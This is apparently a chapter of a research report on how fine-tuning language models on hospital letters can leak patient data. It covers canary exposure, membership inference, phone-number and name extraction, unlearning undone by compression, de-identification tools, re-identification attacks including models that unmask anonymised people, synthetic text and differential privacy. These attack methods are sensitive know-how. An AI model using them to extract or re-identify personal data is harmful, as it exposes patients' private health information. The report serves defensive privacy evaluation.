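Suppose the hospital group plants a letter with a six-digit patient number. The exposure is log₂ of the 1,000,000 possible numbers, about 19.9, minus log₂ of the planted number's rank among them. If the planted number ranks first, the exposure is 19.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10 bits, and an attacker who tried the numbers in order would need 1,000 guesses instead of up to a million. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, points out that without any memorisation the average rank is near the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of about 1. A number that ranks first may still never appear in the model's answers, because the ranking compares it only with other six-digit numbers and some other continuation may be more probable.

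The score depends heavily on how the testers plant the codes. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added 64 planted records whose correct answers included a four-digit reference, which limited exposure to a maximum of 13.3. In one version, the customer's question also contained the reference, and the model learned to copy it. When the researchers hid the reference at test time, median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions of each record. In the other version, they blacked out the reference in the question, and median exposure reached the maximum after only 16 repetitions.

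Removing identifiers from only part of the training data could therefore be worse than removing none. Suppose the hospital group tuned a model to write discharge letters from ward notes, and removed patient numbers from the notes but not from the letters. The model could not copy the numbers from the notes, so it could reduce its training error on them only by memorising them. The group should remove the numbers from both.

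Exposure also depended on how often the other planted records appeared and when the repetitions occurred. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every planted record appeared four times, and 13.3 when some of the others appeared more often. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), moving eight repetitions from the start of training to the end raised median exposure from 3.7 to 13.3. With a learning rate that shrank during training, the same move lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3. A low score from one planted set is therefore weak evidence about real letters, because nobody controls how often or when they repeat.

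### Why average accuracy misleads

A membership test scores each record, and a higher score suggests that the record was in the training data. Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Averages like this can hide serious leaks. A test that identifies 1% of the training letters with certainty and guesses at random on the rest has an accuracy barely above 50%, but for a training set of 100,000 letters it exposes 1,000 patients. Averages can also make a test look more useful than it is, because a test with a respectable AUC can still produce many false alarms. Researchers therefore choose a cut-off that wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of outside records (the false-positive rate) and report the share of training records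 that the test catches at that cut-off (the true-positive rate).

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested whether they could tell which news articles a model had been tuned on. Their method compares the probabilities that the tuned model and its untuned base assign to the same text, using only the places where the tuned model's top prediction was wrong. They tuned each model in two ways, by changing all the weights and by training a LoRA adapter.

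| Model | Tuning | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | All weights | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Adapter | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | All weights | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Adapter | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | All weights | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
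| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Adapter | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

Suppose somebody applies the test to 100,000 letters, of which 1,000 were in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test on the Llama 2 adapter flags 176 training letters and 990 others, so only 15% of its flags are correct, despite an AUC of 0.84. With all weights tuned and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 981 training letters and 99 others, so 91% of its flags are correct.

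### What increases leakage

The tuning method made the largest difference in these tests, and adapters leaked much less. Wang and Li (2025) got a similar result in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, where they let tuned GPT-2 models generate text freely and checked it for copying. When they tuned all the weights, copying rose with model size and with the number of times each text appeared in the training data. With adapters, it stayed near zero throughout.

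But a model that does not copy unprompted may still reveal a record to someone who knows part of it. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) trained adapters for two small models on Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number. Given the text before a number, Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 33.5% of the numbers that had appeared once in training, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B completed 44.8%. For numbers that had appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. Both models may have seen these emails in pretraining, and the paper reports no results for the untuned models, but that would not as easily explain the rise with repetition. The probability a model assigned to its answer was also a good predictor of whether the number was correct (AUC 0.91 for both), so an attacker could often tell which numbers to trust.

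Several passes over the same data also increase leakage. Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1% of GPT-2 XL's training articles after one pass and 90.2% after three, with a 1% false positive rate. Small tuning sets tend to need several passes, and each record then has more influence on the weights. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that the shift in a text's probabilities between the base model and the tuned model is a strong sign that the text was in the tuning data. Enlarging the tuning set reduces leakage only gradually, since Ilić and colleagues' test weakened slowly as the set grew from 10,000 texts to 250,000. That range includes the 100,000 letters Dai and colleagues used.

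Larger models generally leak more. In the table, the Llama 2 adapter leaked over ten times as much as the adapter for the smallest GPT-2. Adapters may therefore protect training records even less in the far larger models of 2026, which none of these studies tested.

### Results from real clinical notes

The study closest to the hospital group's plan found little leakage. At a Munich university hospital, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tuned models on 26,306 German discharge letters to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the letters but not in the plans, much as names would appear in the input but not the output of a model that turns letters into codes. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B the text just before a name and took its most probable continuation. It produced one correct name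 before tuning and one after. When they also supplied the name's first letter, correct answers rose from 25 before tuning to 91 after, but covered only 15 different names both times. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, got fewer names right after tuning than before.

The untuned models had never seen these letters, so their correct answers were guesses from the context or from common names. Any count of leaked names needs a comparison with an untuned model. How often a name appeared in the letters explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the tuned model produced it, so repetition predicts leaks less well in real records than in tests with planted ones.

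In the Yale study *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records to diagnose disease. The models regenerated 3,192 pieces of information that HIPAA protects. The researchers also reviewed 200 outputs by hand and found other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships, in 98 of them. Up to 87% of the text that medical models had memorised in earlier training remained after the models were tuned on a new task.

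In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from American family doctors, with the patients' names left in, and then varied what an attacker might know. When prompted only with public facts such as a patient's age, job and number of children, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When prompted with the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the notes it produced contained passages copied from that patient's records. Among outputs that mentioned the condition, the model identified which patients had had an abortion with an AUC of 0.91 and which had HIV with an AUC of 0.82. It did much worse on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so most of this performance came from memorisation.

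Harmless standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms a patient does not have, made up 36% of the copied tokens. About half the patients in each test had the condition being tested for, whereas about 1% of the patients in the training data had HIV. An attacker who searched everybody would therefore get more false alarms than the test suggests.

The training task probably explains much of the contrast with the Munich study. Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model for three passes to predict every word of the notes, including names and diagnoses, whereas a coding model has to predict only codes. The studies also differ in model, language and method of attack, so a direct comparison would require training models both ways on the same letters.

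### How serious the risk is in practice

Membership inference is weak against models pretrained on very large corpora. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights. One of the strongest known tests never reached an AUC of 0.7 on models trained the ordinary way, in a single pass over the data. For one model, making two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74, which is consistent with the results on tuned models.

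Some earlier reports of success in identifying training texts came from flawed comparisons. If the training texts are older than the outside texts, for example, software can tell them apart by their subject matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never use the model, can do far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks.

Detecting that a text was in the training data is also different from extracting it from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test flagged most confidently, 713 were in the training data, but an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. A hospital should test for both detection and extraction, since neither result predicts the other.

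Sceptics can fairly say that tests on tuned models favour the attacker. Ilić and colleagues assume an attacker with the exact text, the base model and the probability of every token. Al Sahili and colleagues supply the words that came just before the phone number. Ronaghi and colleagues left names in the notes and chose only patients with a sensitive diagnosis. They also skipped the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might have suppressed some of the copying.

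This reply works well for a coding assistant that shows staff nothing but a list of codes, because they could not run any of these attacks through it. It is weaker against a thief with the weights, who can compute every probability. It is weaker too for a model that answers in free text, since employees often know how a letter begins and many people can see an appointment reminder. Attacks also improve. On one set of Wikipedia text, Ilić and colleagues caught 66.3% of the training passages where the best earlier method caught 17.5%, so a model that passed its test in 2025 could fail in 2026. The risk is serious enough to justify removing names, limiting the number of passes and restricting outputs before tuning on patient letters. (Differential privacy is a further option.)

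### Deleting a record after training

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual standard for removing records from a model's weights, which is that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without those records. Retraining meets this standard by definition, but the developer has to keep the rest of the training set.

Even retraining may not remove a fact from a model, because doctors often paste text from one note into the next. Ronaghi and colleagues' model copied some passages that were both specific to one patient and medically revealing, and 37.5% of these appeared in several of that patient's notes. If the hospital group deleted only one of a patient's letters before retraining, the new model could learn the same facts from the others. The group would need to search by patient as well as by document.

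Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights. For a large model with all its weights tuned, this takes less computation than retraining, but the unwanted text may come back if the model is later compressed. Organisations often compress a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits, so that it runs on smaller machines. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which compression to 4 bits recovered up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten material. This probably happens because unlearning changes the weights only slightly, and rounding cancels the change.

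Further tuning can have the same effect. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods and found that later training brought back some of the forgotten answers with all three, even when the new text had little to do with the subject. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses, then became worse at recalling them after training on unrelated text. Another round of tuning, on answers the models had generated themselves, raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points. The same tuning did not raise recall in a matched model that had never seen the pairs. The hospital group therefore cannot rely on next year's tuning to remove this year's letters from the model. Recovery was much weaker when the researchers had first applied an explicit unlearning method, so unlearning works better than letting a model forget through further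 training.

Newer unlearning methods hold up better. To test the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000, and compression to 4 bits brought back nothing. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports that memorisation stayed low after compression. These tests used public facts, news and books, so they are indirect evidence about whether a model can forget one patient's letters among 100,000. A group that relies on approximate unlearning should test the compressed version its staff use, and test it again after every round of tuning.

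## Protecting records with de-identification, synthetic text and differential privacy

Removing a letter from a tuned model is difficult, and so is checking that the removal worked. The hospital group has more control before and during training. It can remove identifying details from the letters, tune on artificial letters instead of real ones, or change the training procedure so that no single letter has much effect on the weights.

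### What HIPAA counts as de-identified

HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not cover de-identified records. The regulation, which is online as eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, allows two ways of de-identifying them. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to patients or to their relatives, employers and household members:

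- names
- places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a postcode can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates, except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs
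- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify somebody. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* gives the example of a patient whose unusually large multiple birth was in the news. Removing the listed identifiers from that patient's record would not be enough. But knowing about published re-identification methods does not by itself count as actual knowledge, so a hospital can rely on Safe Harbor even if its staff have read studies showing how the method can fail.

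Free text makes the de-identification standard harder to apply because someone has to decide, for example, whether "5/97" is a date or a ratio. HHS would let a hospital keep "Newark, NJ" in its notes if nobody can tell whether it refers to the patient's address. The hospital can also keep doctors' names.

The alternative to Safe Harbor is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient, and documents the analysis. An expert can allow details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as admission dates, if the rest of the data and the recipient make the risk low enough. HHS gives no number for "very small". *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11, from Ontario's privacy commissioner. Some experts put an expiry date on their conclusions, because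 technology and the available information change.

HHS accepts that both standards leave some risk. Neither is enough to make the letters anonymous under the GDPR.

### How a removal tool processes a letter

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, describes a free tool called DeidSharp that runs on a single workstation, so no text leaves the hospital. It processes a letter in five steps:

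1. Several detectors read the letter at the same time. One looks for text with a regular shape, such as phone numbers and dates. Another, a small model trained on hospital notes, looks for names and places.
2. A language model (Gemma 4 26B) reads the letter in overlapping chunks of 2,000 characters and lists every identifier it finds. Its prompt includes forty short fictional notes with the correct answers.
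3. The software searches the letter for each item on the list and discards any that the model invented or reworded.
4. Fixed rules discard findings that Safe Harbor allows, such as a bare year or an age under 90.
5. The software replaces everything that any detector found. If one detector fails, the whole run stops, because otherwise a crash would look the same as a letter with nothing to remove.

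The tool can replace an identifying detail with a blank or a realistic invented one. Invented details give more protection when the tool misses a real name, because readers cannot easily tell that name from the fake ones around it.

### How many identifiers the tools miss

Burkin compared two versions of DeidSharp with other open tools on 889 identifiers in nursing notes and 29,023 in discharge summaries. The fuller version uses all its detectors, and the lighter one leaves out the small model trained on hospital notes. Recall here is the share of identifiers that a tool at least partly removed, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers.

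| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, all detectors | 98.9% | 54% | 95.3% | 96% |
| DeidSharp, lighter version | 96.5% | 83% | 94.0% | 99% |
| Stanford/Penn model | 96.1% | 64% | 73.8% | 98% |
| Philter (fixed rules) | 91.5% | 7% | 99.4% | 72% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.8% | 59% | 28.8% | 96% |

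The tools rank differently on the two sets of notes, so a published score is weak evidence of how a tool will do on a particular hospital's letters. Philter's 99.4% also overstates its performance, because it covered only 83% of the identifying characters, leaving parts of many identifiers visible. Burkin tested the other tools without adapting them, and both sets of notes contained realistic fakes in place of the original identifiers. In the discharge summaries, 44% of the identifiers were names that Burkin's software had filled in where the type of the original was unclear. The Stanford/Penn model found only 41% of these names, but over 99% of the other identifiers.

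Even a de-identification tool with a low miss rate leaves many identifiers in a large set of records. Burkin's discharge summaries averaged 59 identifiers each, so 100,000 similar summaries would contain 5.9 million. A tool with 99% recall would leave 59,000 of these in the text, and one with the 95.3% recall that DeidSharp achieved would leave about 277,000. If the misses at 99% were spread at random, 45% of the summaries would still contain at least one identifier. In practice, a tool that misses a surname once will probably miss it again in the same summary, so fewer summaries would be affected, but some would keep several identifiers. If each of the 600 million messages in Spirit Airlines' archive contained one name, 99% recall would leave 6 million names.

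Many of the identifiers that de-identification tools miss are local. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the 5,322 identifiers. Stanford's TiDE found 75.9%, though without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local terms such as "TCH" for the hospital or the names of its buildings. When the prompt named these categories, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61. Adding a second model to check the first did not improve the results.

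The models also removed 414 details that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all to be genuine identifiers. Recall measured against human marking can therefore be too high, because it leaves out identifiers that both the annotators and the model missed.

Removal rates also depend on which identifiers are counted. In an often-quoted result, Llama 3 70B removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German letters. According to *Morpheus* (2026), that figure covers only the patient's name, birth date, number and address. It excludes dates of care and details of the institution, which made up 254 of the 271 identifiers that Morpheus's own tool missed in Greek notes.

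### Recognising a patient without the name

A letter can still identify a patient after a tool has removed every listed detail. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Paradox of De-identification*, 2026) ran Philter on 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They trained a small language model to guess six facts from the scrubbed notes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They then searched a database for patients who matched those guesses and picked one at random.

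At best, this attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common values. For 100,000 patients, that would be 340 correct identifications. But the attacker would also have about 290 wrong names for every right one, could not tell which were right, and would need a complete list of the hospital's patients. Still, scrubbing removed little of the information about where patients lived. The model predicted the borough with an AUC of 0.83 from the original notes, 0.78 from the scrubbed ones and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone. Some of the 0.78 may come from identifiers that Philter missed.

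Other attacks have been more successful. In Morris (2024), *DIRI*, a language model matched 9% of notes from Weill Cornell Medicine to the right patient after a tool had masked everything it recognised as identifying.

When models with web search try to identify people, their high-confidence guesses can also be much more accurate than their guesses overall. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit, then asked other models to name the people. The best identified 47% to 48% of them. In six of the attacking set-ups, 18% to 45% of all guesses were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of high-confidence guesses. Masking the names of people, places and organisations helped little. In a sample of interviews that the models could identify, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews after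 masking.

Most patients have published much less about themselves than these people had, so the rates would be lower for discharge letters. They could be nearly as high for a patient whose accident was in the local newspaper. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but a hospital can't replace diagnoses this way if it wants to train a clinical coding model.

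### Synthetic letters

Instead of cleaning the real letters, the group could tune its coding model on invented ones. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to produce them. Each real record has a label, which for a hospital letter would be its diagnosis codes. The developer tunes a model to write each record from its label, then prompts it with the same mix of labels and collects the output. The group would get letters about invented patients, with about the same proportion of hip fractures as in the real letters.

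Synthetic text loses some of the original's value as training data. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on synthetic versions of nine medical, financial and legal datasets and tested them on real text. They rarely did as well as classifiers trained on the originals. A classifier that sorts passages from cancer research reached an F1 of 0.74 when trained on real passages and 0.53 when trained on synthetic ones. Another did just as well with synthetic discharge summaries as with real ones. The models that generated the text had at most eight billion weights, and a stronger model might lose less.

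Synthetic letters can also leak, because a generator tuned on real letters may repeat parts of them. Meeus and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews and news articles, to which they had added extra records, each repeated several times. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text then ran a membership inference test, checking whether a given record fitted the text's common word sequences unusually well. The test had an AUC of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. A planted record had to appear eight times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the tuned model itself.

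Models memorise very unusual records best, but these records were harder to detect in the synthetic text because prompts for ordinary records seldom make a model reproduce them. This offers some reassurance to patients with unusual histories, but a hospital that tests for leaks by planting bizarre records would underestimate the leakage.

Some methods use private records as seeds for a public model's synthetic text instead of tuning a model on them. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports that software detected personal details in 0.5% to 1.2% of the resulting samples, though the model may have invented some of these details. Even if few samples contain names, a synthetic letter could still closely follow one real patient's history. To limit that risk for every patient, the developer has to protect the generator.

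### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Suppose D is the hospital's set of letters and D′ is the same set with one letter left out. M is the training procedure, which uses random numbers and so can produce different weights from the same data. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a certain sentence with a certain patient's diagnosis. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets (in either order) and every S,

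P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

A small ε means that the hospital would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model without the letter. At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so if δ is negligible, studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the letter was used by at most 7.4. An attacker who starts at a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 7.4 / 8.4, or about 88%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%.

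| ε | e^ε | A 50% belief can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

These are upper limits against the strongest possible attacker, and real attacks may achieve much less. A model trained at ε = 8 may resist every known attack, but only testing could show this, because the guarantee itself allows an attacker to be nearly certain. There is no agreed safe value of ε, though Sun and colleagues note that experts consider an ε of at most 5, or even at most 1, a strong guarantee.

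The term δ allows a small chance that the limit fails. With 100,000 letters, the group would want a δ far below 1 in 100,000. If δ were 1 in 100,000, a procedure that published each letter with that probability would meet the definition and expose one patient on average.

The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone later does to the model, as long as they do not use the original letters again. This property is called post-processing. Compressing the model or tuning it further on other text cannot weaken the guarantee, whereas either step can bring back material that a developer tried to make a model unlearn. The guarantee also covers any number of synthetic letters that the model writes.

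### Training with noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, which modifies the ordinary training loop. In ordinary training, software takes a batch of texts and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that says how to adjust each weight to predict the batch better. DP-SGD works as follows:

1. The software picks the batch at random, giving every letter the same small chance of inclusion. Since an attacker does not know which batches included a letter, this strengthens the guarantee.
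2. It computes a separate gradient for each letter.
3. It clips each gradient g to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1, a letter with a gradient of length 5 has every number divided by 5, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. No letter can now pull the weights further than C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier. The software divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights.
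5. An accounting program adds up the privacy lost over all the steps and reports the ε for the chosen δ. More steps or less noise give a larger ε.

Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient because the amount of noise added to the total is fixed. With C and σ both equal to 1, each number in the average gradient gets noise of about 0.01 in a batch of 100 letters and 0.0001 in a batch of 10,000.

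Google used this method for VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters that it pretrained entirely with differential privacy. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the average batch had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Each batch was still only about 0.004% of the 13 trillion training tokens. A hospital with 100,000 letters has to choose between small batches, which are noisy, and large ones, which include each letter more often, so random sampling hides it less.

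### Protecting a record, a person or a company

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers split long documents into several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record.

For a group of k records, ε grows to k × ε, and δ grows as well. If a patient has five letters in the tuning set and training uses ε = 2 per letter, the patient's ε is 10. The limit on how sure an attacker can become that the patient's letters were used, starting from 50%, then rises from 88% to over 99.99%. To give every patient the same guarantee, developers have to sample patients instead of letters and clip the combined gradient of all of a patient's letters. The model then has fewer units to learn from, so the same ε reduces accuracy more.

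Protecting a whole organisation is harder still. If five hospitals tune a model together, noise strong enough to hide whether one of them took part would drown most of what the other four contributed. (Noise in federated training runs into this problem when there are few participants.)

Differential privacy is also unsuited to protecting know-how. In Brown's example of the manufacturer, the valuable information was a pattern that preceded many machine failures. Differential privacy's guarantee covers single records and is designed to let the model learn patterns that many records share. It would protect an engineer mentioned in one report, but the warning signs would still end up in the product that rivals can buy.

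### What the noise costs

VaultGemma did about as well on standard tests as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 1B (no privacy) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

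Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, since VaultGemma used the data and design of the older Gemma 2. Google's researchers also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some passages.

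General knowledge suffered most, which fits the results of Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained adapters for GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science topics too recent for its pretraining data. They then had it write articles on those topics and used software to measure the percentage of its claims that the real articles supported.

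| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-J) | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary tuning raised accuracy on the AI topics by 4.8 points. With differentially private tuning at ε = 16, only 0.9 points of that gain remained, and at ε = 8 the model did slightly worse than the untuned model. On science topics, where the original model already knew more, the private versions kept about a third of the gain. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the results are still discouraging because the formal privacy guarantee is already very weak at ε = 8.

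The private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims, so the hospital group would need to count correct codes instead of relying on perplexity.

Ramesh and colleagues also taught the much smaller GPT-2 a set of invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. With only 30 facts, the noise was large compared with the data, so the thresholds would differ for 100,000 letters. But a model trained with noise would probably still learn common diagnosis codes and miss those that appear in only a handful of letters. Patients with rare diseases also most need protection.

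Newer methods are designed to preserve more of what the model learns. *DP-SelFT* (2026) chooses which parts of the model receive the noisy updates, and reports consistently better accuracy than earlier methods under the same privacy guarantee.

Private synthetic text has performed worse than private tuning. In Sun and colleagues' test on cancer research, the classifier's F1 was 0.53 with unprotected synthetic passages but fell to 0.17 when the researchers trained the same generator at ε = 4. The classifier reached 0.31 with another type of generator. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.09.

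Sun and colleagues could still detect membership at low values of ε, sometimes more often than the differential privacy guarantee seemed to allow. They suspect that the models had already seen some of the "private" test data in pretraining, which the guarantee does not cover. This is less of a worry for letters that have never left a hospital than for leaked or published records, where it could undermine a claim that the tuned model is private.

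### Choosing a protection

| | Guarantee | Cost | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | None; recall measured on a sample | About 9 days on one workstation for 100,000 letters, at DeidSharp's 7.5 seconds each | High; DeidSharp removed under 1% of the other text |
| Synthetic text | None, unless the generator has one | Tuning a generator, writing the letters and checking them | Usually lower than real text, and much lower with differential privacy |
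| Differential privacy | Mathematical, for the chosen unit and the tuning data only | Large batches, separate gradients and expert accounting | Low for rare facts, better for common patterns |

De-identification is the best starting point for a medical coding model that only the group's own coders use. It keeps nearly all the medical content, and any names it misses matter less if the model can output only codes. The group should add its hospitals' abbreviations to the de-identification tool's instructions, check the results by hand on a few hundred of its own letters, and replace identifiers with invented ones. It can then add differential privacy and measure how much accuracy the model loses on common codes and on rare ones.

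The case for differential privacy is strongest when the weights or a set of synthetic letters will leave the group, because nobody can then control which attacks people try. The group could tune at several values of ε and find the lowest one at which the model is still useful. If that value is 16, the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, and the group would be safer keeping the model on its own machines.

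## Fine-tuning inside the organisation's own systems

A hospital group that wants to tune a model without sending its letters outside the organisation has to start from an open-weight one. According to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 run only on a vendor's cloud, while GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models run on anyone's hardware if it has enough capacity. Once the group has downloaded the weights, the letters, the training and the tuned model can all stay on machines it controls.

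### Choosing a model and its licence

The licence determines what an organisation may do with weights it downloads. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. Meta's licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to companies based in the EU, so a hospital group there would have no right to tune the model even if it found the files online. Terms can change between releases, so the group's lawyers should read the licence for the exact version it plans to use.

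A model's licence does not show where its training text came from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The EDPB expects an organisation to check whether the base model was built lawfully, but its privacy officer may therefore have little documentation to work from.

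The strongest open-weight models are also very large. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) names Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, as the best American one in December 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Tunguz. A narrow task like proposing codes may not need a model nearly that large, and the cheapest way to find out is to run several untuned models on a few hundred letters that human coders have already coded.

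### Whole documents or labelled examples

In continued pretraining, the model is trained to predict every token of the internal documents, as in ordinary pretraining. In tuning on labelled tasks, each example pairs an input with the desired output, such as a letter with its codes, and only errors in predicting the output change the weights.

Continued pretraining needs no labels, so a company can use every wiki page it has. It teaches vocabulary and background facts, but the gains can be small. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J on whole Wikipedia articles and raised its accuracy on recent AI topics by only 4.8 points. Cook and colleagues nearly quadrupled Llama 3's F1 for diagnosis codes with labelled tuning. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but labelled tuning is the obvious choice for a model that assigns diagnosis codes. It is probably also safer, because Ronaghi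 and colleagues' model, which copied so much from patients' notes, was trained to predict every word of them.

Internal data may contribute less than the tuning itself. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Russian company T-Tech tuned Qwen3-32B to serve more than 200 internal applications. The team also released a version trained the same way but without the internal data, so readers can separate the effect of the data from that of the tuning.

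| Model | Office requests | Following format rules | Searching internal documents | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 59.5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 29.3 |
| Tuned without internal data | 66.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 34.8 |
| Tuned with internal data | 69.6 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, untuned | 65.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 46.2 |

(Higher is better throughout. The first three columns use tests that T-Tech built from its own traffic, and language models judged many of the answers.)

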